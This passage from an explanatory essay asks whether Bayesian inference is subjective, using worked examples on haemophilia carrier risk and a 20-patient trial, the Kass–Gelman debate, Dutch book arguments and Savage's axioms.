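# Is Bayesian inference inherently subjective? The prior, the likelihood and the assumptions behind statistical methods

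## How Bayesian and classical inference work

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data that uses probability to describe what is unknown. An analyst starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of a quantity and revises it when data come in, using a rule from elementary probability theory. The method is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose essay on the problem appeared in 1763, after his death. Pierre-Simon Laplace extended it and applied it across the sciences. In the twentieth century most statisticians adopted a different approach, developed chiefly by Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson and now called classical or frequentist statistics. Frequentists judge a method by how it would behave over many repetitions of a study, and they do not assign probabilities to the unknown quantity itself. Bayesian methods came back late in the century,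 largely because new algorithms made the computations feasible, as Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes recount in *The Bayesian Way* (2025).

An old objection to Bayesian inference is that someone has to choose the starting distribution, so the conclusion reflects that person's opinions. The strength of this objection depends on what the starting distribution does in the calculation.

The *parameter*, often written θ, is the unknown quantity that an analysis tries to learn. A *data model* is an assumed probability distribution for the data given each value of the parameter. For instance, if a coin lands heads with probability θ and the tosses do not affect one another, the data model gives two heads in a row a probability of θ². The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data under each possible parameter value, read as a function of the parameter with the data held fixed. The word misleads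 people because, in everyday English, the likelihood of a value sounds like the chance that the value is correct. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) warn against this reading in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*.

The *prior* is the probability distribution that the analyst gives the parameter before using the data at hand, and the *posterior* is the distribution after using them. Bayes's rule connects the two:

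P(θ | data) = P(data | θ) × P(θ) / P(data)

The vertical bar means "given". As *Data analysis recipes* (Hogg, 2012) shows, the rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of a particular value of θ together with the observed data equals both P(θ) × P(data | θ) and P(data) × P(θ | data). Setting these equal and dividing by P(data) gives the rule. P(data) is the same for every value of θ and only scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The posterior is therefore proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

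### A prior that comes from biology

Haemophilia is a bleeding disorder whose main forms come from a faulty gene on the X chromosome. A man has one X chromosome, so he has the disease if it carries the faulty gene. A woman has two, and she is a carrier if one of them has the faulty gene, usually with mild symptoms or none. Each child of a carrier, son or daughter, has a one-half chance of inheriting the faulty gene, according to *How Hemophilia Is Inherited*, a page from the US public health agency CDC.

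Take a woman whose mother is certainly a carrier and whose father does not have the disease. The parameter here has only two possible values, carrier and not a carrier, and the prior is 1/2 for each. She has two sons, neither of them affected. If she is a carrier, the probability of that is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 (assuming the boys are not identical twins, who would share one draw of the gene). If she is not, it is 1. *An Introduction to Risk Analysis in Inherited X-Linked Recessive Disorders*, a guide to genetic counselling, sets the calculation out as a small table:

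| | Carrier | Not a carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Likelihood (two unaffected sons) | 1/4 | 1 |
| Prior × likelihood | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Posterior | 1/5 | 4/5 |

The last row comes from dividing each product by their sum, 5/8. A third unaffected son would lower her chance of being a carrier to 1/9. The counsellor gets the same answer by starting again with all three sons or by taking 1/5 as the new prior and adding only the third. The likelihood of 1 is rounded up very slightly, since a new mutation can give a non-carrier's son haemophilia, with a probability of roughly one in ten thousand.

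Of 1,000 women with this family history and two sons each, about 500 are carriers, and about 125 of those carriers have two unaffected sons. Practically all of the 500 non-carriers also have two unaffected sons. So about 125 of the 625 women with two unaffected sons are carriers, or one in five, a frequency that a researcher with enough family records could check.

The counsellor's prior of 1/2 comes from the way chromosomes separate when egg cells form. It is the same whoever does the calculation, so the counsellor is not making a subjective choice. But whether this woman carries the gene was settled at her conception, so the 1/2 describes what the counsellor knows about her rather than a chance event that has yet to happen.

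Even within genetics, the prior can quickly become less certain. Suppose a woman with no family history of haemophilia has one affected son. She may not be a carrier, because the mutation may be new in him. Her prior is now the proportion of carriers among women in general, which depends on how often mutations arise and how many children affected men have. The counselling guide assumes that mutations are ten times as common in sperm as in eggs and that affected men have half as many children as other men. On those figures the prior is 46µ, where µ is the mutation rate in eggs. Multiplying by the likelihood of 1/2 for a carrier gives 23µ, compared with about µ for a non-carrier. The µ cancels, so the posterior is 23/24. If mutations were equally common in both sexes and affected men had no children, the prior would be 4µ and the posterior 2/3. Studies of such families find that the mother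 is a carrier in about 85 to 90% of cases, which falls between the two results. The counsellor is still doing science, but the prior now depends on estimates that a colleague could reasonably question.

### Fourteen patients out of twenty

Now suppose that 20 patients take a new treatment and 14 improve. The parameter θ is the recovery rate, the proportion who would improve among all patients like these. The standard data model is the binomial. It assumes that every patient has the same probability θ of improving and that one patient's outcome has no bearing on another's. Under it, the probability of 14 improvements in 20 is

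38,760 × θ¹⁴ × (1 − θ)⁶

where 38,760 is the number of ways to pick which 14 of the 20 improve. With the data fixed, this is the likelihood. It is 0.192 at θ = 0.7, 0.037 at θ = 0.5, 0.009 at θ = 0.9 and 0.002 at θ = 0.3. So a recovery rate of 0.7 makes the result about five times as probable as a rate of one half does. The area under the whole curve from 0 to 1 is 1/21, which would be a strange total for a probability distribution, but the likelihood is not a probability distribution for θ and its area need not be 1.

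The analyst also needs a prior to calculate a posterior, and here it can't be derived from genetics. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over every recovery rate from 0 to 1. Laplace used it to represent ignorance, but a doctor who had seen similar drugs fail would probably choose a different one.

Multiplying the likelihood by a flat prior leaves its shape unchanged, so the posterior is proportional to θ¹⁴(1 − θ)⁶. This is a Beta distribution. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, so the flat prior is Beta(1, 1). Sosa and colleagues derive that if the prior is Beta(a, b) and y of n patients improve, the posterior is Beta(a + y, b + n − y), which here is Beta(15, 7).

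The posterior can answer most of the questions a doctor might ask:

- Its mean is 15/22, or 0.682, and its peak is at 0.70.
- It puts 95% of its probability between 0.48 and 0.85 (with 2.5% left over on either side).
- It puts a probability of 0.96 on a recovery rate above one half.

The posterior mean is slightly below 0.70 because it is a weighted average of the prior's mean, 0.5, and the observed proportion, 0.70, with weights of 2/22 and 20/22. All these figures describe the probability distribution of θ itself, and they depend on the binomial model and the uniform prior.

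### The classical treatment

A frequentist uses the same 14 out of 20 and the same binomial model, but treats θ as a fixed, unknown number with no probability distribution, either before or after seeing the data. The usual estimate is the observed proportion, 0.70, which is also the value that maximizes the likelihood.

To test whether the treatment's recovery rate differs from one half, the frequentist computes a *p-value*. Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA Statement on p-Values* gives the informal definition that the American Statistical Association approved in January 2016: the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be "equal to or more extreme than its observed value". Here the model is the null hypothesis, a binomial with θ = 1/2. Under it, 14 or more improvements have a probability of 0.058. Six or fewer are just as far from the expected ten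 and have the same probability, so the two-sided p-value is 0.115. If the true rate were one half, between 11 and 12% of repeated trials would give a result at least this lopsided. The p-value is above the conventional cut-off of 0.05, so a journal would call the result "not significant".

The figure of 0.115 is not the probability that the recovery rate is one half, because the calculation assumes that the rate is one half.

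A *confidence interval* extends the same reasoning to every possible recovery rate. As Greenland and colleagues explain, one can test each value in turn and keep those that the test does not reject. For 14 out of 20, keep every θ under which a result as high as 14 has a probability of at least 2.5%, and a result as low as 14 does too. The values that survive run from 0.46 to 0.88, and this is a 95% confidence interval. One half is among them, as the p-value implies. (The quick textbook formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.50 to 0.90, and is rough with so few patients.)

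The 95% describes the procedure. Neyman, who introduced these intervals in the 1930s, proved that if researchers keep computing them in valid applications, 95% of the intervals will contain the true value. When the data are whole numbers of patients, the exact method produces intervals that contain it at least 95% of the time. The theory does not assign a probability to the single interval from 0.46 to 0.88, which either contains the true recovery rate or does not.

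Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and teachers of statistics. Misreading p-values as probabilities of hypotheses was common in every group. In one of the studies, 562 Dutch students and researchers read that a 95% confidence interval for a mean ran from 0.1 to 0.4, and then judged six statements about it, all of them false. One was that the true mean had a 95% probability of lying in that range. Only about 2% of the participants rejected all six. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire's wording, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but people also read confidence intervals as if they were posteriors under many other wordings.

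### Where the two treatments differ

Bayesian and classical methods often produce nearly the same interval but interpret it differently. Kass (2011), in *Statistical Inference*, gives an example with 49 measurements that average 10.2, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The 95% confidence interval for the true mean is 10.2 ± 2/7, or about 9.91 to 10.49. A Bayesian who starts from a very wide prior gets practically the same interval. The frequentist can say only that 95% of intervals made this way would contain the true mean, while the Bayesian can say that this one contains it with probability 0.95.

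Both statements rest on the same assumption about how the measurements vary. Both analyses of the 20 patients likewise rely on the binomial model. If some patients had a much better chance of improving than others, or if they shared a ward and an infection, that model would be wrong and both analyses would be less reliable. Kass counts the prior as one more part of the Bayesian's statistical model, alongside the assumptions that a frequentist also makes.

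Apart from the prior, Bayesians and frequentists disagree about what probability can describe. Kass contrasts the statement that a fair die has a 1/6 chance of landing on 3 with the statement that he is 90% sure the capital of Wyoming is Cheyenne. The first describes variation in the world, while the second describes a person's knowledge, since the capital of Wyoming does not vary. Frequentists use probability only for variation, so they do not assign one to a recovery rate, which is fixed. Bayesians apply the same rules of probability to both kinds of statement.

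This wider use of probability requires a prior, because an analyst needs a probability for the recovery rate before the trial to calculate one after it. Hogg says that a prior brings in new assumptions and also new capabilities. Without a prior, an analyst can still ask which recovery rates are consistent with 14 out of 20, but cannot say that one consistent rate is more plausible than another.

Many Bayesians see nothing unusual in needing a prior. The statistician Andrew Gelman argued in *All statistical conclusions require assumptions* (2019) that a prior can be as subjective or as objective as any other assumption in a model, and he titled a later post *Bayesian probability like frequentist probability is a model based activity* (2025). Critics answer that the binomial model at least describes something patients do, whereas someone simply chose the uniform prior on their recovery rate.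 This raises the question of whether the need for a prior makes the result for the 20 patients a matter of personal opinion, which did not arise for the haemophilia carrier's daughter.

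## What "subjective" means, and the argument in dispute

Whether the result for the 20 patients is a matter of personal opinion depends on what counts as a personal opinion, and statisticians who call a method "subjective" don't all mean the same thing. A 2011 exchange in *Statistical Science* illustrates this difference well because the two statisticians involved agreed about nearly everything else.

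### The exchange of 2011

It began with the article by Kass from which the example of 49 measurements came. Kass thought that most working statisticians had left the quarrel between Bayesians and frequentists behind, and he wanted a philosophy that fitted what they do. He called it *statistical pragmatism* and described it as five attitudes:

- Confidence intervals, significance tests and posterior probabilities are all valuable tools.
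- Dice and cards supply the basic intuitions about probability, and mathematics extends them to less obvious cases.
- Long-run frequencies are important, but a single event can have a probability without them.
- An analyst who reports a 95% posterior interval need not add that the 95% is a personal probability.
- Every inference uses a statistical model, which belongs to a "theoretical world", and the conclusions are useful if that world matches the real one reasonably well.

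The pragmatist position depends mostly on its attitude to models. A pragmatist treats the interval from 9.91 to 10.49 as conditional on assumptions. If the measurements were a random sample from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the interval would have a probability of 0.95 of containing the true mean. A Bayesian adds the prior to these assumptions. Neither the Bayesian nor the frequentist has to refer to infinite repetitions or private beliefs.

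Kass thought Bayesians needed such a way out. Frequentists had long complained that priors are subjective, and some Bayesians had replied that all inference is subjective and treated this as a strength. Kass saw some truth in the reply but found it unsatisfying, since one purpose of science is to get beyond personal decisions. Harold Jeffreys had tried to build Bayesian inference without personal beliefs. But Leonard Savage and later writers, arguing from the coherence of a person's probabilities and choices, persuaded Kass that "the only solid foundation for Bayesianism is subjective". He called this position a "solipsistic quagmire" (solipsism is the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind). He also suspected that priors had always bothered frequentists less than the Bayesian claim to reach compelling conclusions with almost no logical drawbacks.

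In a reply to the article, Gelman (2011), in *Bayesian Statistical Pragmatism*, clearly disagreed with only two of Kass's statements. One was that scientists fundamentally believe the theoretical and real worlds to be aligned. Gelman said that he often uses models with obvious flaws and finds them useful anyway. The other was the sentence about the only solid foundation, and his answer to it takes up a single paragraph. It has four steps:

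1. Except in the simplest examples, a Bayesian probability comes from a model, and so does a frequentist one. Physical randomization, such as tossing coins, anchors the model at one end. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and the frequencies with which such statements prove true, anchors it at the other.
2. Most of the power of a Bayesian inference typically comes from the likelihood and not from the prior.
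3. Other methods carry assumptions too. Gelman's examples include additive models, in which the effects of several causes simply add up, and logistic regression, a standard formula for the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. "Even the Wilcoxon test is based on assumptions!" he wrote, referring to a test that compares two groups using only the rank order of the measurements.
4. The word "subjective" should therefore apply to all these methods or to none. Until critics accept it for their own methods, Gelman prefers to speak of "assumptions" and "scientific judgment".

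The claims about the likelihood and about other methods support each other. A Bayesian and a frequentist who analyse the 20 patients share the binomial model, so they also share whatever judgement went into choosing it. If the likelihood influences the result much more than the prior does, the prior adds little to the judgement both sides already accept. The claim about calibration addresses a separate complaint, that Bayesian probabilities are opinions by their nature, however little the prior contributes. The argument depends on whether "typically" covers the case at hand and whether the assumptions of other methods resemble a prior in the respect that worries the critic, and critics differ in what worries them.

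### Four meanings of the word

Medieval philosophers used "subjective" for the real state of a thing and "objective" for what someone perceives or thinks, roughly the reverse of modern usage. Marc Vandemeulebroecke, a statistician at the drug company Novartis, pointed this out in the discussion printed with Gelman and Hennig's *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2017). In the same discussion, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers quoted Jeffreys, who by 1963 wanted the word "subjective" "discarded as hopelessly confusing".

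Statisticians still misunderstand each other over the word "subjective". When Larry Wasserman described Bayesian inference as the analysis of subjective beliefs, Gelman objected in a 2014 blog post that the probabilities in his own work were no more subjective than the normal distributions in any frequentist textbook. Gelman had taken the word as an accusation, but Wasserman was using it to distinguish two uses of probability, and he replied in the comments that he had meant "non-frequency".

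The dispute mixes at least four meanings of "subjective". A probability can be subjective because it measures *how strongly a person believes something*. The genetic counsellor's prior of 1/2 for the haemophilia carrier's daughter is subjective only in this sense, since it describes what the counsellor knows but comes from biology and can be checked.

A result can also be subjective because it *depends on the analyst's choices*. Gelman and Hennig describe a study in which Hennig and a colleague sorted more than 17,000 people into social strata, partly by their savings. They used the logarithm of savings because the difference between $1 million and $2 million seemed to them about as important as the difference between $1,000 and $2,000. But zero has no logarithm, so they had to add a constant to everyone's savings. If the constant is $1, the distance between having nothing and having $100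 is about the same as the distance between $100 and $10,000, and people without savings end up in a group of their own. If it is $200, the first distance is only about a ninth of the second. The choice of constant changes the strata, but it doesn't express a belief about a fact, because the constant has no true value. The choice isn't arbitrary either, since the analysts could argue from the purpose of the study that a constant of $1 produces an artificial group.

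Something is subjective in the sense of *arbitrary* when there is no good reason to prefer it to the alternatives. The p-value cut-off of 0.05 is nearly arbitrary. If 15 of the 20 patients had improved, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.041, which is significant at a cut-off of 0.05 but not at 0.04. Yet a researcher who follows the convention makes no personal choice and expresses no belief about the treatment.

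Finally, critics call an assumption subjective when it is *not open to testing*. In the comments under Gelman's post, the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the example of assuming that the rooster's crow does not cause the sun to rise. Observation alone can't test this, however many mornings someone records, because the crow and the sunrise always come together. Testing it would take an experiment, such as silencing the rooster. Yet nobody thinks the assumption is arbitrary, and people don't reach different conclusions because of it.

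### How far the argument answers each charge

Gelman's comparison with other methods works best against the complaint about choices. Someone chose the binomial model for the 20 patients and chose to count improvement as yes or no instead of measuring how much each patient improved. Gelman and Hennig list many such decisions that frequentists also make. An election analyst, for example, can model who won or the margin of victory, and modelling only who won throws information away. In a later post, *Bayesian inference with informative priors is not inherently "subjective"*, Gelman says that an informative prior, one that favours some values strongly enough to affect the answer, is no more subjective than the decision to run a logistic regression, if the prior is based on background information. The claim about the likelihood concerns how much choices matter, since two analysts with different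 priors will reach similar conclusions if the likelihood dominates.

Neither point answers the complaint about beliefs. A p-value is not anyone's degree of belief, but a posterior that starts from a doctor's opinion is the doctor's updated opinion, even if it depends mostly on the likelihood. To answer the complaint, Gelman needs the claim about calibration. If a method's 95% statements prove true about 95% of the time, their accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. He concedes that choosing the set of events for the check takes some judgement, as choosing the imagined repetitions does for a frequentist.

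Whether a prior is arbitrary depends on the reasons behind it, so a general argument can't settle that charge either way.

Testing is the hardest of the four. In the same comments, Pearl argued that data can eventually expose a wrong assumption about how measurements vary, but not a wrong prior. A trial with 20,000 patients would show whether improvement differed between wards, and so whether the binomial model was adequate. It would also measure the recovery rate very precisely, but a single rate can't show whether a uniform distribution correctly described the uncertainty about it. Gelman and Hennig reply that analysts can estimate many priors from observed frequencies. Wagenmakers added that a prior and a likelihood together predict the data and that one can score the prediction. For instance, a prior concentrated on recovery rates around 10% would have made 14 improvements in 20 extremely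 improbable, so that result would count heavily against it. A single trial can therefore discredit a bad prior but can't do much to confirm a good one, and in that respect Pearl has identified a real difference between the prior and the data model.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, objected to the conclusion in *Objective/subjective, dirty hands and all that*, a 2014 post on the blog Error Statistics. She accepts that human judgement enters every study, but denies that this makes all methods equally subjective. Her main concern is whether an analyst can find out how those judgements affected the result.

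The trial of 20 patients illustrates Mayo's point. Suppose its sponsor chose so few patients to save money. If the true recovery rate were 0.7, only about 42% of trials this size would produce a p-value below 0.05. Anyone can calculate this, whatever the sponsor's motives, and conclude that a non-significant result is weak evidence against a recovery rate of 0.7. She fears that a Bayesian who need only keep their probabilities consistent with one another could change the prior until the posterior looked right, and that no comparable check would catch it.

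Gelman replied under her post that priors and data models both come from a mixture of judgement, feasibility and convention, and that analysts can base both on hard data. Mayo granted that he tests his models, including the priors, and that he might be an "error-statistical" Bayesian, a term of approval from her. She is right that people can all make choices without being equally subjective, but her objection has much less force against a prior that the analyst has tested.

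### Replacing the two words

By 2017 Gelman wanted to stop using the words "subjective" and "objective". In a paper presented to the Royal Statistical Society that April, he and Christian Hennig, a statistician then at University College London, complained that people use "objective" both to describe a method and to praise it. A method with no settings for the analyst to choose is objective in the descriptive sense. Its promoters then treat this as a merit, although the lack of settings may make the method worse, and the analyst still has to judge whether to trust it for the data at hand. In Gelman and Hennig's experience, the fear of seeming subjective also leads researchers to ignore relevant information and hide the decisions they have made.

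Gelman and Hennig propose seven virtues instead. Four replace "objectivity":

- *Transparency*: define concepts clearly, follow open plans, and state the assumptions, including those that no one can verify.
- *Consensus*: take account of existing knowledge, follow accepted rules where they are reasonable, and give reasons that others could share.
- *Impartiality*: consider competing theories, look for sources of bias, and stay open to criticism.
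- *Correspondence to observable reality*: connect the model to things people can observe, and say what would count against it.

Two replace "subjectivity":

- *Awareness of multiple perspectives*.
- *Awareness of context dependence*, which includes honesty about the researcher's own position and goals.

The seventh, *investigation of stability*, belongs to both words. It means finding out whether the conclusions survive different reasonable assumptions and new data.

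One of Gelman and Hennig's examples applies to the 20 patients. You can improve the rough textbook interval by adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures before calculating. That turns 14 out of 20 into 16 out of 24, and the 95% interval becomes 0.48 to 0.855, almost the same as the Bayesian interval from the uniform prior. The frequentist justification is that intervals made this way contain the true value closer to 95% of the time than the textbook intervals do. But 16/24 is also the posterior mean for a Bayesian who starts from a Beta(2, 2) prior, which mildly favours rates near one half. Gelman and Hennig think it is pointless to ask whether the adjusted interval is more subjective than the original. The useful questions are why someone would add those four patients and how well the intervals perform.

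Most of the discussants liked the list, but several doubted that it would change much. In Celeux, Jewson and colleagues' *Some discussions on the Read Paper “Beyond subjective and objective in statistics”* (2017), the Bayesian statistician Christian Robert agreed that every statistical procedure involves choices by its operator, but he doubted that switching terms would make this clearer to everyday users. Few statisticians take pride in being subjective, he observed, and most use the word to disparage somebody else. He also thought that most users of statistics could not or would not spell out their assumptions, often because they are unaware of them. He rejected consensus as a necessary virtue and wanted the list to include spelling out untestable assumptions about data collection and being aware of how the analyst sets a method's adjustable constants. In the same collection, Gilles Celeux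 doubted that analysts can make complicated Bayesian models transparent without extensive and demanding checks of how the answer changes with the prior.

The historian of statistics Stephen Stigler objected that philosophers have examined "objective" and "subjective" for generations but have not examined the new words in the same way. He added that major gains in science have come from challenging the consensus, and that "transparency" was fast becoming a buzzword. Gelman and Hennig answered that they might agree from a purely intellectual point of view, but that arguments over the old words had "polluted the discourse in statistics". Their answer is a reasonable defence of the list as a guide to good practice, but it doesn't settle the disagreement with Kass, since a researcher can be transparent about a prior that is only a hunch.

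### Three kinds of Bayesian

Part of the disagreement comes from the fact that people who use Bayes's rule do different things with it. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, distinguishes three kinds of Bayesian:

- The *subjective* Bayesian has a prior that represents their beliefs about the parameter before seeing the data.
- The *formal* Bayesian uses the prior as a technical device. It may be the usual one for the problem, an easy one to calculate with, or one that produces reliable estimates.
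- The *model-based* Bayesian has a prior that describes something in the world, such as the way a manufacturer built the machine that the analyst is monitoring.

Ritov doubts that the model-based kind are Bayesians, because any frequentist would use such a prior too. The haemophilia calculation is of this kind, and Ritov thinks Bayes's own was too. Bayes imagined throwing a ball onto a table and marking where it stopped, then throwing another ball repeatedly and counting how often it stopped to the right of the mark. With 20 further throws there are 21 resting points, and the marked one is equally likely to be in any position from left to right, so every count from 0 to 20 has a probability of 1/21. Assuming this for every possible number of throws is mathematically the same as giving the unknown rate a uniform prior, so in Bayes's experiment the uniform prior follows from how the balls are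 thrown. Historians disagree about what Bayes believed, and Richard Price, who submitted the essay, wrote more than half of the published text. But the example shows that the same prior can describe a physical process when applied to a table and be only an assumption when applied to a drug.

Subjective Bayesians in the strict sense may be rarer than their critics suppose. The philosopher Jan Sprenger, another discussant of Gelman and Hennig's paper, doubted that any Bayesian statistician treats the prior as their actual beliefs. He thinks the prior expresses what they would believe if the statistical model were true, though they usually know it isn't.

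Kass had the subjective Bayesian in mind when he wrote about the only solid foundation, and so, for the most part, did Wasserman and Mayo. Gelman mainly defends the model-based kind, whose priors come from observed frequencies and are checked against data. He and Hennig also accept priors that are purely technical devices. They admit that it is often hard to regard a particular study as a random draw from a population of studies, as a frequency reading of the prior requires.

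The trial of 20 patients could involve any of the three. If the analyst takes the prior from the recovery rates in records of many similar treatments, the prior describes something in the world, and Gelman's comparison of it with other modelling assumptions is at its strongest. A doctor who has only a hunch about the treatment is in the position Kass described. An analyst who uses the uniform prior because textbooks do is a formal Bayesian, and Ritov holds that the posterior is then justified only if all reasonable priors would give practically the same one.

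## Probability as coherent personal belief

When Kass wrote that Bayesian inference has no solid foundation except a subjective one, he had in mind a group of theorems about bets and preferences. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, independently developed the idea behind them in the 1920s. The American statistician Leonard Savage took it much further in a 1954 book. All three defined a person's probabilities by the choices that person would make, then argued that anyone whose choices are consistent must follow the ordinary rules of probability. On this view a prior is a belief, so it doesn't have to be based on a frequency.

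De Finetti defined probability in terms of prices (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Interpretations of Probability*). Your probability for rain tomorrow is 0.25 if 25p is the price at which you would just as soon buy as sell a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, compare the method for finding this price to two greedy children sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. The person names a price, and an opponent then decides which of them buys and which sells. Someone who thinks rain has a probability of 0.25 but names 10p may have to sell a ticket for 15p less than they think it is worth, and if they name 40p, they may have to buy one for 15p more than they think it is worth.

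### The Dutch book argument

Suppose a person will buy or sell two tickets at 60p each, one that pays £1 if it rains and one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells the person both tickets, the person pays £1.20 and collects £1, losing 20p whatever the weather. If the person had priced each ticket at 40p, the bookmaker would have bought both for 80p and collected £1. Only prices that add up to £1 prevent a guaranteed loss. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a *Dutch book*, and a person whose prices don't allow one is *coherent*.

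De Finetti extended the argument to conditional probabilities, and so to Bayes's rule. Consider a £1 bet that a drug works, on the understanding that the bet is off, and the seller refunds the price, if a coming trial fails. A doctor gives a probability of 0.5 to the trial succeeding and 0.4 to the trial succeeding and the drug working. The probability that the drug works, given a successful trial, should then be 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Suppose the doctor prices the conditional bet at 0.60 instead. The bookmaker makes three trades:

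- buy the conditional bet from the doctor for 60p;
- sell the doctor, for 40p, a £1 ticket on the trial succeeding and the drug working;
- buy from the doctor, for 30p, a ticket that pays 60p if the trial succeeds.

The doctor ends up 10p worse off in every case.

The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out the reasoning in four premises:

- A person's degrees of belief match their betting prices.
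- If the prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.
- A person with such prices is therefore open to losing money to a bookmaker, come what may.
- Anyone who is open to such a loss is irrational.

It follows that degrees of belief ought to obey the rules of probability. The premise about the guaranteed loss is a theorem, and the objections concern the other three. Hájek adds that the argument also needs a converse theorem showing that coherent people are not exposed to a guaranteed loss, since otherwise there would be no point in being coherent. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman separately proved this converse in 1955.

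The price someone will accept for a bet need not match their degree of belief. Hájek's example is someone who needs £1 for the bus home and will gamble at terrible odds to get it. The price they pay reflects their need for the bus fare, not their opinion about the bet. Most people would also name a lower price for buying than for selling. A person who will buy the rain ticket for 30p or less and sell it for 50p or more may be safe from a Dutch book, but has no single probability for rain. Some bets also never pay out, because nobody can settle them. Nobody will ever learn the exact recovery rate behind the 14 improvements in 20, so a ticket on its being above one half is worth little to a sensible buyer, however confident they are.

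People can refuse bets, and they may never meet a cunning bookmaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the incoherent prices that expose someone to a sure loss also allow a set of bets that guarantees a gain, if the opponent takes the other side. So the threat of losing money can't be what is wrong with incoherence.

Ramsey had a better account of what is wrong. The two weather tickets together pay exactly £1 whatever the weather, so a person who buys them for £1.20 is valuing a certain pound at more than a pound because it comes as two tickets. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later defended this reading, on which the bookmaker only exposes an inconsistency that was already there. It still assumes that two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values. Hájek notes that this can fail, for instance when neither prize alone would cover the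 bus fare but both together would. This is a minor worry for small stakes and simple events. The argument is persuasive as advice to someone who has already decided to express their uncertainty in single numbers, but much less so as proof that everyone must.

The Dutch book argument is also weaker when applied to changes in belief over time. The conditional bet fixes what the doctor should think now about the drug if the trial succeeds, but it doesn't stop the doctor from changing their mind when the result arrives. David Lewis showed that anyone who follows a known rule of revision other than Bayes's is open to a Dutch book made of bets placed at different times. David Christensen replied that a person whose views differ between two times need not be irrational, any more than a husband and wife who disagree, although a bookmaker could profit from the couple too. A Bayesian who adjusts the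 prior until the posterior looks right, as Mayo fears some might, can therefore be coherent both before and after the adjustment.

### Savage's route from preferences to probabilities

Money caused several of these problems, and Savage avoided it by starting from preferences in general. In his system a person chooses among *acts*, and the result of each act depends on which *state of the world* is the true one. Pawitan and Lee illustrate it with bets on a race between three horses:

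| Bet | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | £100 | £0 | £0 |
| B only | £0 | £100 | £0 |
| A or C | £100 | £0 | £100 |
| B or C | £0 | £100 | £100 |

Savage laid down seven axioms. The first is that a person can rank any two acts, and that the rankings never run in a circle. Another is the *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, anyone who prefers a bet on "A only" to a bet on "B only" must also prefer "A or C" to "B or C", because the bets within each pair pay the same if C wins. Two more axioms require that a person's ranking of prizes does not depend on which state is true, and that someone who would rather back one horse than another for a £100 prize would make the same choice for a £10 prize. The person must also prefer at least one outcome to another. The last two axioms, which are more technical, require that the world can be divided into events as improbable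 as one likes, and that the rankings extend to acts with infinitely many possible results.

From these Savage proved that the person behaves as if they had exactly one probability distribution over the states and a scale of values for the outcomes, and always chose the act with the highest average value. The probabilities come from comparing bets. If you have no preference between a bet that pays £100 if horse A wins and one that pays £100 if a card drawn from a shuffled pack is a heart, your probability that A wins is 1/4. It is still 1/4 if the race is already over but you haven't heard the result. In statistics, a recovery rate is also fixed but unknown, so Savage's theorem gives the person a probability distribution for it too.

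Real people break the axioms. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, which Pawitan and Lee also discuss, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". With red, black and yellow in place of horses A, B and C, these preferences violate the sure-thing principle. These people seem to dislike bets with unknown odds. Savage regarded his axioms as a guide to good choices, not a description of actual ones. His own first reaction to a similar puzzle, by the economist Maurice Allais, broke the axioms, and when he found this out he corrected the reaction.

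The statistician Glenn Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, thought this claimed too much. He saw an analysis in Savage's style as an argument by analogy, which compares a person's problem with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy is sometimes convincing, but sometimes other arguments are better. An analyst who knows as little about a new drug as Ellsberg's gambler knows about the black balls has some reason to resist the analogy.

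### Lindley's case against classical methods

In *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, the British statistician Dennis Lindley (1990) used coherence to criticize classical statisticians, who he said judge each study separately and never ask whether their treatments of different studies fit together.

Suppose a laboratory tests a null hypothesis against one specific alternative, and a coin toss decides whether it runs a small study or one with 25 times as many patients. If the alternative is true, it shifts the average result by one standard error in the small study and by five in the large one. A researcher who sets the false-positive rate at 5% in both will miss a real effect in 74% of small studies and in almost no large ones, or 37% overall. A researcher who allows 9.6% false positives in the small study and 0.4% in the large one also averages 5%, but misses only 31%. The convention of using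 5% in every study is therefore worse by its own standard, the long-run rate of errors.

Lindley showed that the way to avoid this is to minimize a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, with the same weights in every study. The better policy here weights a false positive a little over twice as heavily as a miss. Lindley interpreted the ratio of the weights as the ratio of the hypotheses' prior probabilities. His result is a real problem for anyone who uses a fixed cut-off, but it doesn't show that the weights are beliefs, because they could equally well reflect how much harm each error does.

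Lindley also pointed out that three sets of axioms lead to probability: Savage's and Ramsey's, which start from decisions; de Finetti's, which use scores or bets on predictions; and one that measures uncertainty against a standard, as with the card and the horse. He knew of none that leads to confidence intervals. He conceded that some axioms lead to a range of probabilities instead of a single one, which would suit the person who buys at 30p and sells at 50p, but he rejected them because they don't always recommend one course of action. That is a reasonable requirement for a theory of decisions, but it was Lindley's choice and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

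### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

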